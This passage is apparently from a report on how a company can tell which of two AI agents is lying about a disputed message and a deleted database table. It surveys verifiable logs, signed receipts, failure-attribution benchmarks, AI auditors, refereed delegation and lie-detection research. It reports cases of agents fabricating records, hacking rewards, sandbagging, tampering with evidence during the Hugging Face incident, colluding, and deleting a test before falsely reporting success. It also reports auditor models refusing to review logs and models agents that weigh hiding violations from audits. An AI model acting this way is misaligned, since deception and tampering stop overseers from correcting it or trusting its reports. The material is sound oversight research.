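As evidence for the gap between integrity and completeness, Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay*, by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026). They gave a coding harness called aider a hash chain over its own record, then made it write a false record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. A log outside the harness flagged all 28 omissions and fabrications, but the hash chain flagged none because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

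The outside log, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger, recorded activity at two points the harness could not avoid. One part logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other logged the processes the harness started and the files it changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been fabricated or altered.

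These 28 runs were an easy test because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed all the rules before collecting records from runs on another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 clean records. On an earlier set it found 109 of 115, but its false alarm rate there is less clear because it flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions written beforehand and only one after the researchers added more.

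The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the harness SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs, for this reason or one other, and the records still looked complete. A gap in Deployer's log therefore does not prove that Deployer hid something. Most companies currently cannot check for such gaps, because none of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can verify without trusting the software that wrote it.

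Reading a record more closely is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Researchers altered 115 records in one place each and asked AI models and people to spot the altered copies.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

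Sonnet was about ten times as likely to flag an altered record as a clean one, so its flags are worth following up. But it missed half the alterations, and when the harness had left out a reply, Sonnet could hardly tell the record from an honest one. It called 7 of 14 such records unfaithful, and 5 of 13 honest ones. Newer models may spot clumsy edits better, but no reader can recover a message from a record that contains no trace of it.

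A ledger of model traffic can miss a change made to the handover message before it reaches the model. If Deployer's harness changed "test run only" to "run", both the record and the model's side of the ledger would contain "run". Dai and colleagues built a similar trap, in which software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The process log revealed the lie in all 11 runs where the test had failed, because it held the test's real exit code. A text message has no exit code, so the company would need a copy made before the message reached Deployer's harness.

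### Receipts and witnesses

The service that receives an agent's request is well placed to keep such a copy. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service signs a receipt for each request. If Builder sends its message through a messaging service, Sello works as follows:

1. Builder presents a token that authorises it to use the service. The token includes a public key belonging to the company.
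2. The service handles the message and writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of what came in and what went back.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it, and signs it with its own key.
4. It publishes the receipt in a public log built as a Merkle tree, whose roots independent witnesses also sign.
5. The company finds the receipt using a fingerprint of Builder's token, checks the signatures and decrypts it.

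The receipt contains only a fingerprint of the message, but the company can hash "test run only" and "run" in the format Builder used and see which one matches. Neither agent can forge the receipt without the service's key. In Figuera's tests, making a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

Receipts don't guarantee completeness either. An agent that passes a note through a shared file instead of the service leaves no receipt. The public log might return ten valid receipts when twenty exist. A service that colludes with whoever runs the agent can also sign a false receipt. The company might notice only if other services took part in the same action and their receipts conflict with it. A more basic obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption at zero as of May 2026.

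A company that controls its own harness can close part of this gap by letting an action run only after it has been logged. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of agent non-repudiation. The company first chooses which actions count, such as messages and database commands. For each one, the record must tie together the agent that acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the order of events. Neither the agent nor its operator can then deny or alter any of these without a checker noticing and finding the altered entry.

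To ensure completeness, Keita and Homan require that no action take effect until its entry is in the log. A gate in front of the database would meet this requirement if it recorded each command and the agent behind it before letting the command through, and if Deployer had no other way in. Telling Deployer to log its own commands would not be enough, because a faulty agent could act and skip the entry. Keita and Homan's own software enforces the requirement with a hook where the agent calls its tools, though they concede that such software can't withstand someone who controls the operating system.

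If Builder and Deployer talk directly, the receiver of each message is one of the agents in the dispute. PeerReview, the system Haeberlen and colleagues built for networks of computers that don't trust each other, handles this by having both sides sign for each message when it is exchanged. Builder would enter the message in its log, sign the new fingerprint and send both to Deployer. Deployer would check that the fingerprint fits the message, enter both in its own log and return a signed acknowledgement. After that, Deployer can't claim to have received "run", because it has no signature from Builder for that text, and the signature it does have stops Builder from claiming to have sent something else.

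Either agent might still keep two logs and show them to different audiences. PeerReview therefore assigns every computer a few others as witnesses. The witnesses collect the signed fingerprints the computer has issued and request a single log that contains them all, which a computer with two logs can't produce. They also rerun the log through a reference copy of the software to check that the computer behaved correctly. Rerunning the log assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, which is generally untrue of AI agents, but the exchange of signed messages doesn't depend on that assumption.

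Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- **For faulty computers:** if one breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct computer, every correct computer will eventually have proof against a faulty participant in the chain of messages, or suspect it permanently. This may be an accomplice that passed on the effects. A computer that never acknowledges a message from a correct one also ends up under permanent suspicion.
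- **For correct computers:** no correct computer ever has proof of misbehaviour against another correct one, or suspects it forever. A computer that comes under suspicion because of a slow network can clear itself by answering.

An honest agent in a mutual accusation lacks the guarantee that PeerReview gives correct computers. That guarantee holds only if messages eventually get through and nobody can forge signatures. Catching faulty computers also requires that every computer either is honest or has at least one honest witness. PeerReview can't verify what a computer reports about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Similarly, signed messages could prove that Builder called its script harmless without showing whether that was true.

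### Gaps that better cryptography won't close

Companies often give several agents the same login. If Builder and Deployer share a database account, the database's log will show that the account deleted the table at 02:14, but not which agent was using it. The fourth email in Zhao's example was undecidable for this reason. Separate credentials for each agent are easy to set up, but the company has to issue them before the disputed action happens.

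A log may also lack the field needed to settle the dispute. Zhao found this problem in a draft internet standard for managing agents' identities. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log that met only this minimum might record that Builder sent a message at 02:10 but not the message's text.

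Better auditing can also lead agents to hide more. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to put into covering it up. Write g for what it gains from the violation, F for the penalty if an audit detects it, c(x) for the cost to the agent of a level of concealment x, and s(x) for the chance that an audit still detects the violation. To deter the agent, the probability of an audit has to reach the largest value, over all levels of concealment, of

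(g − c(x)) ÷ (s(x) × F)

Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty 100, and obeying the rule is worth 0. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time. For a cost of 5, the agent can reduce this to 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Probability of an audit | Value of violating openly | Value of violating and concealing | Agent's best choice | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 4 | Violate openly | 4.5% |
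| 20% | −8 | 1 | Violate and conceal | 4% |
| 30% | −17 | −1 | Obey | – |

Quadrupling the number of audits makes detection slightly less likely, because the agent starts concealing evidence. Under the formula, the threshold for deterrence is 25%, and doubling the penalty would halve it. But if the agent can erase the evidence completely at a cost of 8, it gains 2 whatever the company does, so neither audits nor penalties will deter it.

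Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits are enough if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't find out in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can be large. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses a different model and also finds that more credible provenance checks give agents more incentive to tamper with the evidence. Both results assume that agents weigh gains against penalties, which may not describe some agents well. Concealment may also use none of an AI agent's own resources, since the agent uses the provider's computers.

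The Hugging Face incident partly fits the pattern. Many agents already had the answers they needed, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them, so they kept attacking other systems to find ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader performed no such check. Investigators observed tampering, but evidence of the main violation survived it. The company should therefore put the records beyond the agents' reach before it increases the number of audits.

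### The records that would settle the handover case

To decide what the message said, the company needs two copies of it that neither agent could have altered, one from when it left Builder and one from when it reached Deployer. A messaging service outside both harnesses could supply both copies. Without one, the model provider may have them, because Builder's model wrote the message and Deployer's model received it in a request. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the outside ledger exactly.

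| Copy leaving Builder | Copy reaching Deployer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "test run only" | "test run only" | Deployer's account is false |
| "run" | "run" | Builder's account is false |
| "test run only" | "run" | Both accounts are true, and something changed the message on the way |
| "run" | "test run only" | Both accounts are false |

The findings depend on this being the only relevant message. To rule out an impostor who wrote at 02:12, the company also needs a complete list of what reached Deployer before 02:14, with a separate credential for each sender. To find out who deleted the table, it needs the database's own entry for the command, tied to a credential that only one agent holds.

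None of this yet shows that anyone lied. If Deployer's account is false, the company can tell a lie from a sincere mistake by checking whether the request Deployer's model received in the morning still contained "test run only".

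## Finding the step where the two accounts part

Builder and Deployer disagree about a single message, so the company knows which record to look for. Disputes often involve more than one message. Two agents may have exchanged hundreds of messages and commands before a job failed, and each may say only that the other ruined it. Someone then has to find the step that the dispute depends on, either by reading the log for the mistake or by replay, which means running the recorded work again from the same inputs to see whether it gives the same result.

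### The decisive step

Finding which agent, at which step, caused a joint task to fail is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined it with a counterfactual test: would the task have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at this step? Everything before the step stays as it was, and everything after it follows from the corrected action. Write τ for the course of the failed task, τ(i, t) for the course it would have taken if agent i had acted correctly at step t, and Z for the outcome, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Agent i's action at step t is a decisive error if

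Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

Several steps may pass this test, in which case Zhang and colleagues take the earliest.

Suppose the company had asked only for a test, but Builder wrote "run", and Deployer ignored a standing instruction to try every script on a copy of the database first. The table would have survived if Builder had written "test run only" or if Deployer had used the copy. Both steps are decisive, and Builder's came first, so the failure is Builder's.

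The failure would be Deployer's under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by which blame falls at the earliest point where failure became inevitable. An error does not make failure inevitable while a later agent still has the job of catching it. In the paper's example, one agent makes up a fact, and a verifier two steps later is supposed to detect such inventions. If the verifier lets the fact through, the failure is the verifier's.

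Chen and colleagues' rule suits an overseer who wants to know whether the safeguards worked, while the earliest-error rule shows where the trouble started. The company should choose a rule before it reads the log, because each agent has an interest in the rule that clears it. Even with an agreed rule, the right step isn't always obvious. Three experts took about 84 hours in total to label 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before they discussed them.

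### Reading the log with a model

Those 184 failures make up a benchmark called Who&When. They come from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer questions by browsing the web and reading files. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a model find the decisive error:

- **Whole log:** the model reads everything at once and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
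- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half in the same way until one step is left.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each figure is an average over hand-built and automatically generated systems, and over cases where the model was and wasn't given the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
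|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

A model that sees the whole log can compare what all the agents did, which helps it name the agent at fault, but it is worse than chance at finding the step where the error occurred. A model that goes through the log step by step is better at finding the step but worse at naming the agent, because it often settles on an answer before it has seen enough. On the hand-built systems, Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by having the model name an agent from the whole log, then go step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, though the model had to process 70% more text.

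In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step. On the hand-built systems, the whole-log method came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time. A guess that close can still be useful, because a person can easily read the guessed step and the five on either side.

### Fuller logs and newer methods

These figures are now mostly out of date, partly because the models have improved and partly because the logs were poor. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of its cases, nobody could reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes each agent's inputs, instructions and tool records. They then had an AI agent search these logs for the error. With the full record, it named the right agent in 66% of cases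 and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these fell to 54% and 17%.

When two agents accuse each other, a log of outputs alone can't show which instruction Deployer received, because its fatal command looks the same whether the message before it said "run" or "test run only".

Each TraceElephant failure also comes with a working copy of the system, so the searching agent could go back to a suspected step, change something and rerun it from there. Step accuracy rose only to 33.3%, and agent accuracy hardly moved. For all these figures, the searching agent knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer or reruns, accuracy was 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps.

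Another approach, described in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), is to trace how an error spread. It starts from the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. A model then goes forwards through those steps, marking where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. A separate search looks for loops where agents repeated themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and for each the model judges whether a repair would have saved the task. The method doesn't rerun the task to test that judgement.

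*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a dedicated model on labelled failures. The model represents each step together with its neighbouring steps and the record of the agent that took it.

| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, search of full logs | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, search and reruns | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
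| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, generated | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The results in the table come from different logs, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The hand-built part of Who&When has only 58 logs, and Liao and colleagues beat the previous best step accuracy there by 3.45 percentage points, a difference of two logs. Jiang and colleagues' result is the most impressive, but a trained model may do less well on logs from an unfamiliar kind of system.

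A newer model is not enough by itself. On the TracerTraj logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 32.7% of the faulty steps when simply asked, and Gemini 3.1 Flash found 23.3%. Liao and colleagues' method did worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o. They did not try the strongest closed models of late 2026, which may well do better.

An overseer can't apply the agent figures directly to a case like Builder and Deployer's either. A coin toss between two suspects is right half the time, but most of these systems have more agents, so a random guess is right less often. A method that scores 74% on those systems might score higher with two candidates, or it might fail because one of them is trying to mislead it.

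### AI auditors looking for misconduct

Failure attribution methods are designed to find mistakes, so research on AI auditors, models that read logs for signs of misconduct, is more relevant when one agent is lying.

Much of it relies on MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent logs published by the evaluation organisation METR (2025). The logs are labelled for reward hacking and for sandbagging, in which an agent does badly on purpose. METR found 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking but no natural sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks without getting caught in its code or answers. A second model then removed any mention of those instructions from the written reasoning.

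In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests in October 2026 with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a threshold where auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent logs, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the logs under METR's original prompt. Before relying on an auditor, an overseer should check that it will review the logs.

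Even a 5% false alarm rate is a burden when misconduct is rare. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of flags would be correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not when an overseer has to catch nearly every case.

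A mutual accusation is more favourable to the auditor, because misconduct is no longer rare. If exactly one of two agents is lying, one log in two belongs to a liar. Suppose an auditor flags 80% of liars' logs and 5% of honest ones, and makes its errors independently. If it flags Deployer's log and not Builder's, the two probabilities are

- if Deployer is lying: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76
- if Builder is lying: 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

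The likelihood ratio is 76, so the company would move from even odds to 76 to 1 that Deployer is lying. In 23% of cases the auditor would flag both logs or neither, and the odds would stay even.

That calculation is too generous, because METR's innocent logs came mostly from ordinary work, while both agents in a dispute took part in a job that went wrong. Honest failure can look a lot like misconduct, so *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counted false alarms on honest failures separately. Its main criterion for a usable monitor allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 20% on those failures. If the rate is 20% instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio drops from 76 to 16, and the auditor flags both logs or neither in 32% of cases. The paper also found that a more capable monitor was better at telling honest failure from misconduct.

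None of these tests measured how well auditors detect lies about another agent. The nearest equivalent is sandbagging, in which the model tried to pass off a deliberate act as an honest one. METR found that an auditor needed to see the agent's written reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but not to detect reward hacking. Cheating leaves traces in the code, while a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one. The company should therefore save the agents' reasoning with the other records if the provider makes it available. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that a real saboteur could be subtler.

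Auditors also pick up the point of view of the agent whose log they read. Hall and Thompson quote a warning from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that GPT-5.6 Sol often did this uncritically. An auditor that reads only Deployer's log may just repeat Deployer's account. Reading the logs separately can also hide failures that become visible only when someone compares several logs, as Stein, Brown and colleagues describe in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. It would be sensible to give the auditor both logs together, then repeat the audit with their order reversed.

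The choice of auditor can matter too. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tested how well AI investigators could reproduce an investigation into OpenAI agents that colluded on a message board. The best models recovered up to 51% of the findings. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from a company's internal deployment. This held even when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic, so favoring their own maker doesn't fully explain it. An overseer who uses auditors from two companies might notice such a blind spot.

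### Causing the failure and lying about it

Who&When and TraceElephant consist of ordinary failures, in which no agent was set up to deceive the reader. A high score on them therefore shows that a method can find mistakes that no agent was trying to hide. Real logs may have been tampered with, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

A deeper problem with using failure attribution to find a liar is that failing and lying about it are separate acts, often at separate steps. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent that had to convert a set of software tests failed to convert one, deleted it, and then reported the tests as converted. Other agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work.

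The counterfactual test would find the deletion but can never find a lie told after the damage. If Deployer gives a false account in the morning, correcting that account does not restore the deleted table. The task still fails (Z = 1), so by definition the lie is not a decisive error.

The agent that caused the failure may be the honest one. In the example with the skipped copy, Builder wrote "run" and now denies it, while Deployer ignored a safety instruction but reports the message correctly. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, Deployer is responsible for the loss, but Builder's account is false. A judge who treated responsibility for the loss as proof of dishonesty would wrongly decide against Deployer.

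So the company needs to separate the question of who caused the table to disappear from the question of whose account of the message is true. A lie can be a decisive error if it comes early enough, for instance if Builder had falsely told Deployer at 02:10 that the company wanted the script run for real. But the judge has to establish that the statement was false before counting it as a decisive error.

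### Halving a disputed computation

Refereed delegation can settle some disputes with almost none of the judgement that reading a log always requires. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published the method in 2013, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to machine learning.

A client pays two providers to run the same long program, and they return different results. The client can't afford to run the whole program, but it can run one step. Both providers began from the same state, meaning the same contents of the computer's memory, and ended in different ones. Somewhere, then, there must be a step that they entered in the same state and left in different states. The client acts as referee and finds it like this:

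1. The referee marks out the disputed stretch, which at first is the entire program.
2. Each provider sends a fingerprint of the program's state at the middle of the stretch.
3. If the fingerprints match, the referee keeps the second half. If they differ, it keeps the first.
4. The referee repeats this until the stretch is one step long.
5. It obtains the state before that step, checks it against the fingerprint both providers gave, runs the step and compares the result with theirs.

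Take a program of 1,024 steps in which the providers agree up to state 699 and disagree from state 700 onwards.

| Comparison | State compared | Fingerprints | Stretch left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Match | 512–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Differ | 512–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Match | 640–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 640–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Match | 672–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Match | 688–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Match | 696–704 |
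| 8 | 700 | Differ | 696–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Match | 698–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Match | 699–700 |

Ten comparisons are enough because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The referee then runs only step 700. A program of about a million steps would need twenty comparisons.

If one provider is honest, the referee always accepts its result. Every fingerprint the honest provider sends is correct, so any state on which the two agree is also correct. The program allows only one next state from a correct state. The honest provider has reported that state and the other has reported something else, so the referee can identify the false report by running the step. A dishonest provider can influence which step the referee runs by choosing which false fingerprints to send, but its result for that step will still be wrong. If both providers are dishonest, the referee will reject only one of them and accept a false result from the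 other.

Zhang and colleagues' halving method follows the same pattern, but with a model's opinion in place of a comparison of fingerprints. One wrong opinion sends the search into the wrong half for good. If the model chose the right half 90% of the time, it would get through ten rounds without an error only about 35% of the time. Two fingerprints either match or they don't. (Debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers before a judge, relies on a similar narrowing of the dispute.)

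The guarantee holds only if the parties and the referee agree on the program and its inputs, and the referee can run a step. The same step from the same state must also give exactly the same result on every machine. Otherwise, two honest parties could get different fingerprints because their computers differ, and the referee would wrongly rule against one of them.

Much of what agents do through tools can nearly meet these conditions. Suppose two agents have issued 1,024 recorded commands to a shared set of files, and each blames the other for corrupting them. The company can restore the starting files, rerun the first 512 commands without rerunning either model, and check whether the files are still sound. It then repeats the test at the midpoint of whichever half contains the corruption. Commands that depend on the time or an outside website might give different results when rerun, so the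 company has to use their recorded results. If the corruption never repairs itself, ten checks are enough to find the command that caused it, and the log shows which agent issued that command if each agent had its own login.

### Making a model's computation repeatable

Rerunning the model itself is harder, because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions, and different graphics processors group and order them differently. Two machines that both run the same model correctly on the same text can therefore get slightly different numbers.

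Arun and colleagues solve this with a library called RepOps, which makes every machine do the additions in the same order wherever order matters. In a matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, the entries of the result don't depend on each other, so the machine can still compute them in parallel. It has to follow a fixed order only for the sum inside each entry. RepOps also fixes the random numbers, because language models normally choose each word partly at random.

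Verde, the dispute procedure built on this, must also handle very large states. Hashing the full training state of a model with eight billion parameters takes around 15 seconds, which is too long to do after every step. The providers therefore save hashes only at intervals and send them all at once, and the referee finds the first interval in which they diverge. The providers rerun that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the process repeats until the dispute is narrowed to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the original work. The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation inside the step. If the providers disagree about the results of that operation, the referee runs it itself, using about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The same method works for inference, the process by which a model answers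 a request.

The fixed order slows inference. On one type of graphics processor, a model with one billion parameters took 58% longer than normal, and on a version with more memory, a model with eight billion took 98% longer. Since two providers also have to do the same work, the total processor time is several times that of a single ordinary run. A cryptographic proof that the computation was correct would multiply the amount of computation by at least 10,000.

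In 2025, RepOps worked only when each party ran the model on a single graphics processor at a relatively high numerical precision. The largest models run across many processors at once. A company that rents its model from a provider also can't choose the order in which the provider's machines add numbers. In most disputes between agents today, the company therefore can't replay the model exactly. It can only run the model several times and see how often the model does the same thing.

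### Replay in the handover case

The company can replay this step straight away by restoring a copy of the database from before 02:14 and running Builder's script on it in test mode. If the table still disappears, the script was faulty, and "test run only" would not have protected the table. One of the agents may still be lying about the message, but the message no longer explains the loss.

If test mode works properly, the company can then rerun the agents. It restores Deployer's context from 02:10 and runs Deployer twice, once with "run" added and once with "test run only". Deployer might delete the table after the first message and leave it alone after the second. The company would then know what Deployer does with each message, but not which one it received. Refereed delegation can't help, because it requires the parties to agree on the inputs, and the disputed message is one of Deployer's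 inputs.

Repeated runs do provide some evidence about the message. Suppose the company reruns Builder 20 times from just before it wrote to Deployer, and it writes "test run only" 18 times and "run" twice. That gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "test run only". It then reruns Deployer 20 times with each message. After "run", Deployer deletes the table 18 times, and after "test run only" it does so twice. Since the table did disappear that night, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of "run". The two findings cancel out, and after 60 runs the company is back at even odds. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nothing altered the message on the way.)

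Other rerun results would favour one side, but they would still only be evidence of what the agents usually do. A company investigates nights when something went wrong, which is when an agent is most likely to have done something unusual. Even if Builder writes "test run only" in 99% of reruns, the table may be missing because Builder wrote something else that night.

Exact replay could in principle work better on Builder's side, because the message is an output of Builder's model. A rerun would reproduce the message word for word if the company ran the model itself, did its additions in a fixed order, and had kept Builder's full request and the random numbers used. This would show what Builder's model wrote, but not what reached Deployer. However, a system that stored the request in such detail would almost certainly have stored the reply too, and the company could read that instead.

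## Questioning liars: the evidence from police interviewing

If no surviving record shows what the message said, the company has to question Builder and Deployer. Psychologists have spent decades studying how to question liars, but only human ones. Suppose for now that Builder and Deployer are human technicians, and an interviewer has to find out which of them is lying about the message.

### Judging by impression

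People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged strangers' statements without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. The likelihood ratio for a judgment of "lie" was therefore about 1.2 (0.47 ÷ 0.39), which only slightly raises the odds that the statement is a lie.

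No group of judges averaged more than 73% accuracy, and half of the groups fell between 50% and 58%. Judges who could see the speakers but not hear them did little better than chance. Wanting to be believed also made speakers look less honest. On silent video, judges believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to convince anyone and 47% of those who did. An honest technician who might lose a job over a deleted table may therefore look less honest.

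Results have not improved since. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) had 246 people each judge eight short accounts of an upsetting experience. They recognised 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the false ones, so an overseer would have learned nothing from hearing them call an account a lie. It made no difference whether they watched a video, listened to a recording or read a transcript. People who knew more about which verbal cues are valid gave true accounts slightly higher ratings, but were no better at spotting the false ones.

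### What a second account adds

The judges in these studies mostly heard one statement at a time and had to decide whether it sounded honest enough. In a mutual accusation with exactly one liar, the interviewer only has to decide which account sounds less honest. The general tendency to believe people then does less harm, because the interviewer can't believe both.

A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose each account gives the interviewer an impression of honesty, which can be written as a number. For lies, these numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. For true accounts they follow the same curve, shifted upwards by an amount d′. If lies and truths are equally common, the best rule for a single account is to call it a lie when the impression falls below d′ ÷ 2. The interviewer is then right with probability

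Φ(d′ ÷ 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With two accounts, the interviewer compares the two impressions. The honest person's impression exceeds the liar's by d′ on average. If the two are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √2, because the variances add. The interviewer picks the right person whenever the difference is positive, which has probability

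Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

An accuracy of 54% on single statements corresponds to a d′ of 0.20, which gives 56% accuracy when the interviewer has both accounts. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a d′ of 1.05, which gives 77% with both accounts. So a second account clearly helps a skilled interviewer, but an unskilled one would still decide against the honest technician in 44% of disputes.

Even that gain may not occur in a mutual accusation, where believing one person means disbelieving the other. If every rise in the interviewer's trust in Builder produced an equal fall in trust in Deployer, the standard deviation of the difference would be 2 instead of √2, and accuracy would drop back to 54%. Researchers have rarely tested the comparison directly. Only four of the 384 groups in Bond and DePaulo's analysis had to choose between a lie and a truth, and both came from the same speaker.

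### Scoring what people say

Because body language is a poor guide, researchers have turned to what people say. In criteria-based content analysis, an expert scores a transcript on 19 features that should be more common in true accounts. The features include unexpected complications, unprompted corrections and the amount of detail. The theory is that liars find some of these hard to invent and avoid others for fear of sounding suspicious.

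Honest accounts score higher on average than deceptive ones, but the scores overlap. In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, Brennen and Magnussen (2022) use a 2016 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) to describe what this overlap means in practice. The first and last rows of the table are from that meta-analysis. The middle row comes from the bell-curve model with a d′ of 1, which also closely reproduces the other two rows.

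| Where the expert sets the threshold | Lies caught | True statements called lies | Likelihood ratio of a "lie" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch nearly every lie | 95% | 75% | 1.3 |
| Halfway | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |
| To accuse almost nobody falsely | Under 9% | 1% | Under 9 |

An expert who judges statements loosely enough to catch 95% of lies will also call three quarters of true statements lies, so a "lie" result would raise the odds of a lie only from even to 1.3 to 1. A strict threshold makes that result more informative, but the expert then misses more than nine lies in ten.

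In a dispute, the interviewer would do better to compare the two scores than to use a threshold. If the interviewer applied the 95% threshold to both technicians, the method would reject the liar's account and accept the honest one in about 24% of disputes, do the reverse in about 4%, and treat both accounts alike in the rest. If the company settled those remaining disputes by coin toss, it would be right 60% of the time overall. If it instead always ruled against the technician with the lower score, it would be right 76% of the time under the model.

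That estimate is probably too optimistic. Brennen and Magnussen report a reanalysis which found that researchers had confused how well a statistical program could, at best, separate true statements from false ones with how well people do. Correcting this lowers accuracy on a single statement from about 70% to 58%, which would mean about 61% with two accounts.

Scores also depend on things other than honesty. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, point out that older children score higher than younger ones, and that good interviews produce higher scores than bad ones. If one technician is more talkative than the other, the difference in their scores may partly reflect that. The handover case also gives an expert little to score, because the lie may be one or two words long and the liar can tell the truth about the rest of the night.

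### Four kinds of consistency

Many people, including police officers, think liars contradict themselves and honest people don't. Whether this is true depends on what the interviewer compares. In *The inconsistent suspect*, Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag distinguish four kinds of consistency.

| Consistency | What the interviewer compares | Does it separate liars from honest people? |
|---|---|---|
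| Within a statement | Different parts of one account | Slightly |
| Between repeated statements | One person's accounts on different occasions | Usually not |
| Between people | Several people's accounts of the same event | Sometimes, if the questions are unexpected |
| With outside evidence | An account and independently known facts | Yes, if the interviewer holds the evidence back at first |

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 257 results from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Liars contradicted themselves slightly more than honest people within a single statement, with an average difference of 0.22 standard deviations (this effect size is d′ in the bell-curve model). The difference was fragile and came mainly from outright contradictions, which were rare. The evidence strongly favoured no difference in consistency between repeated statements.

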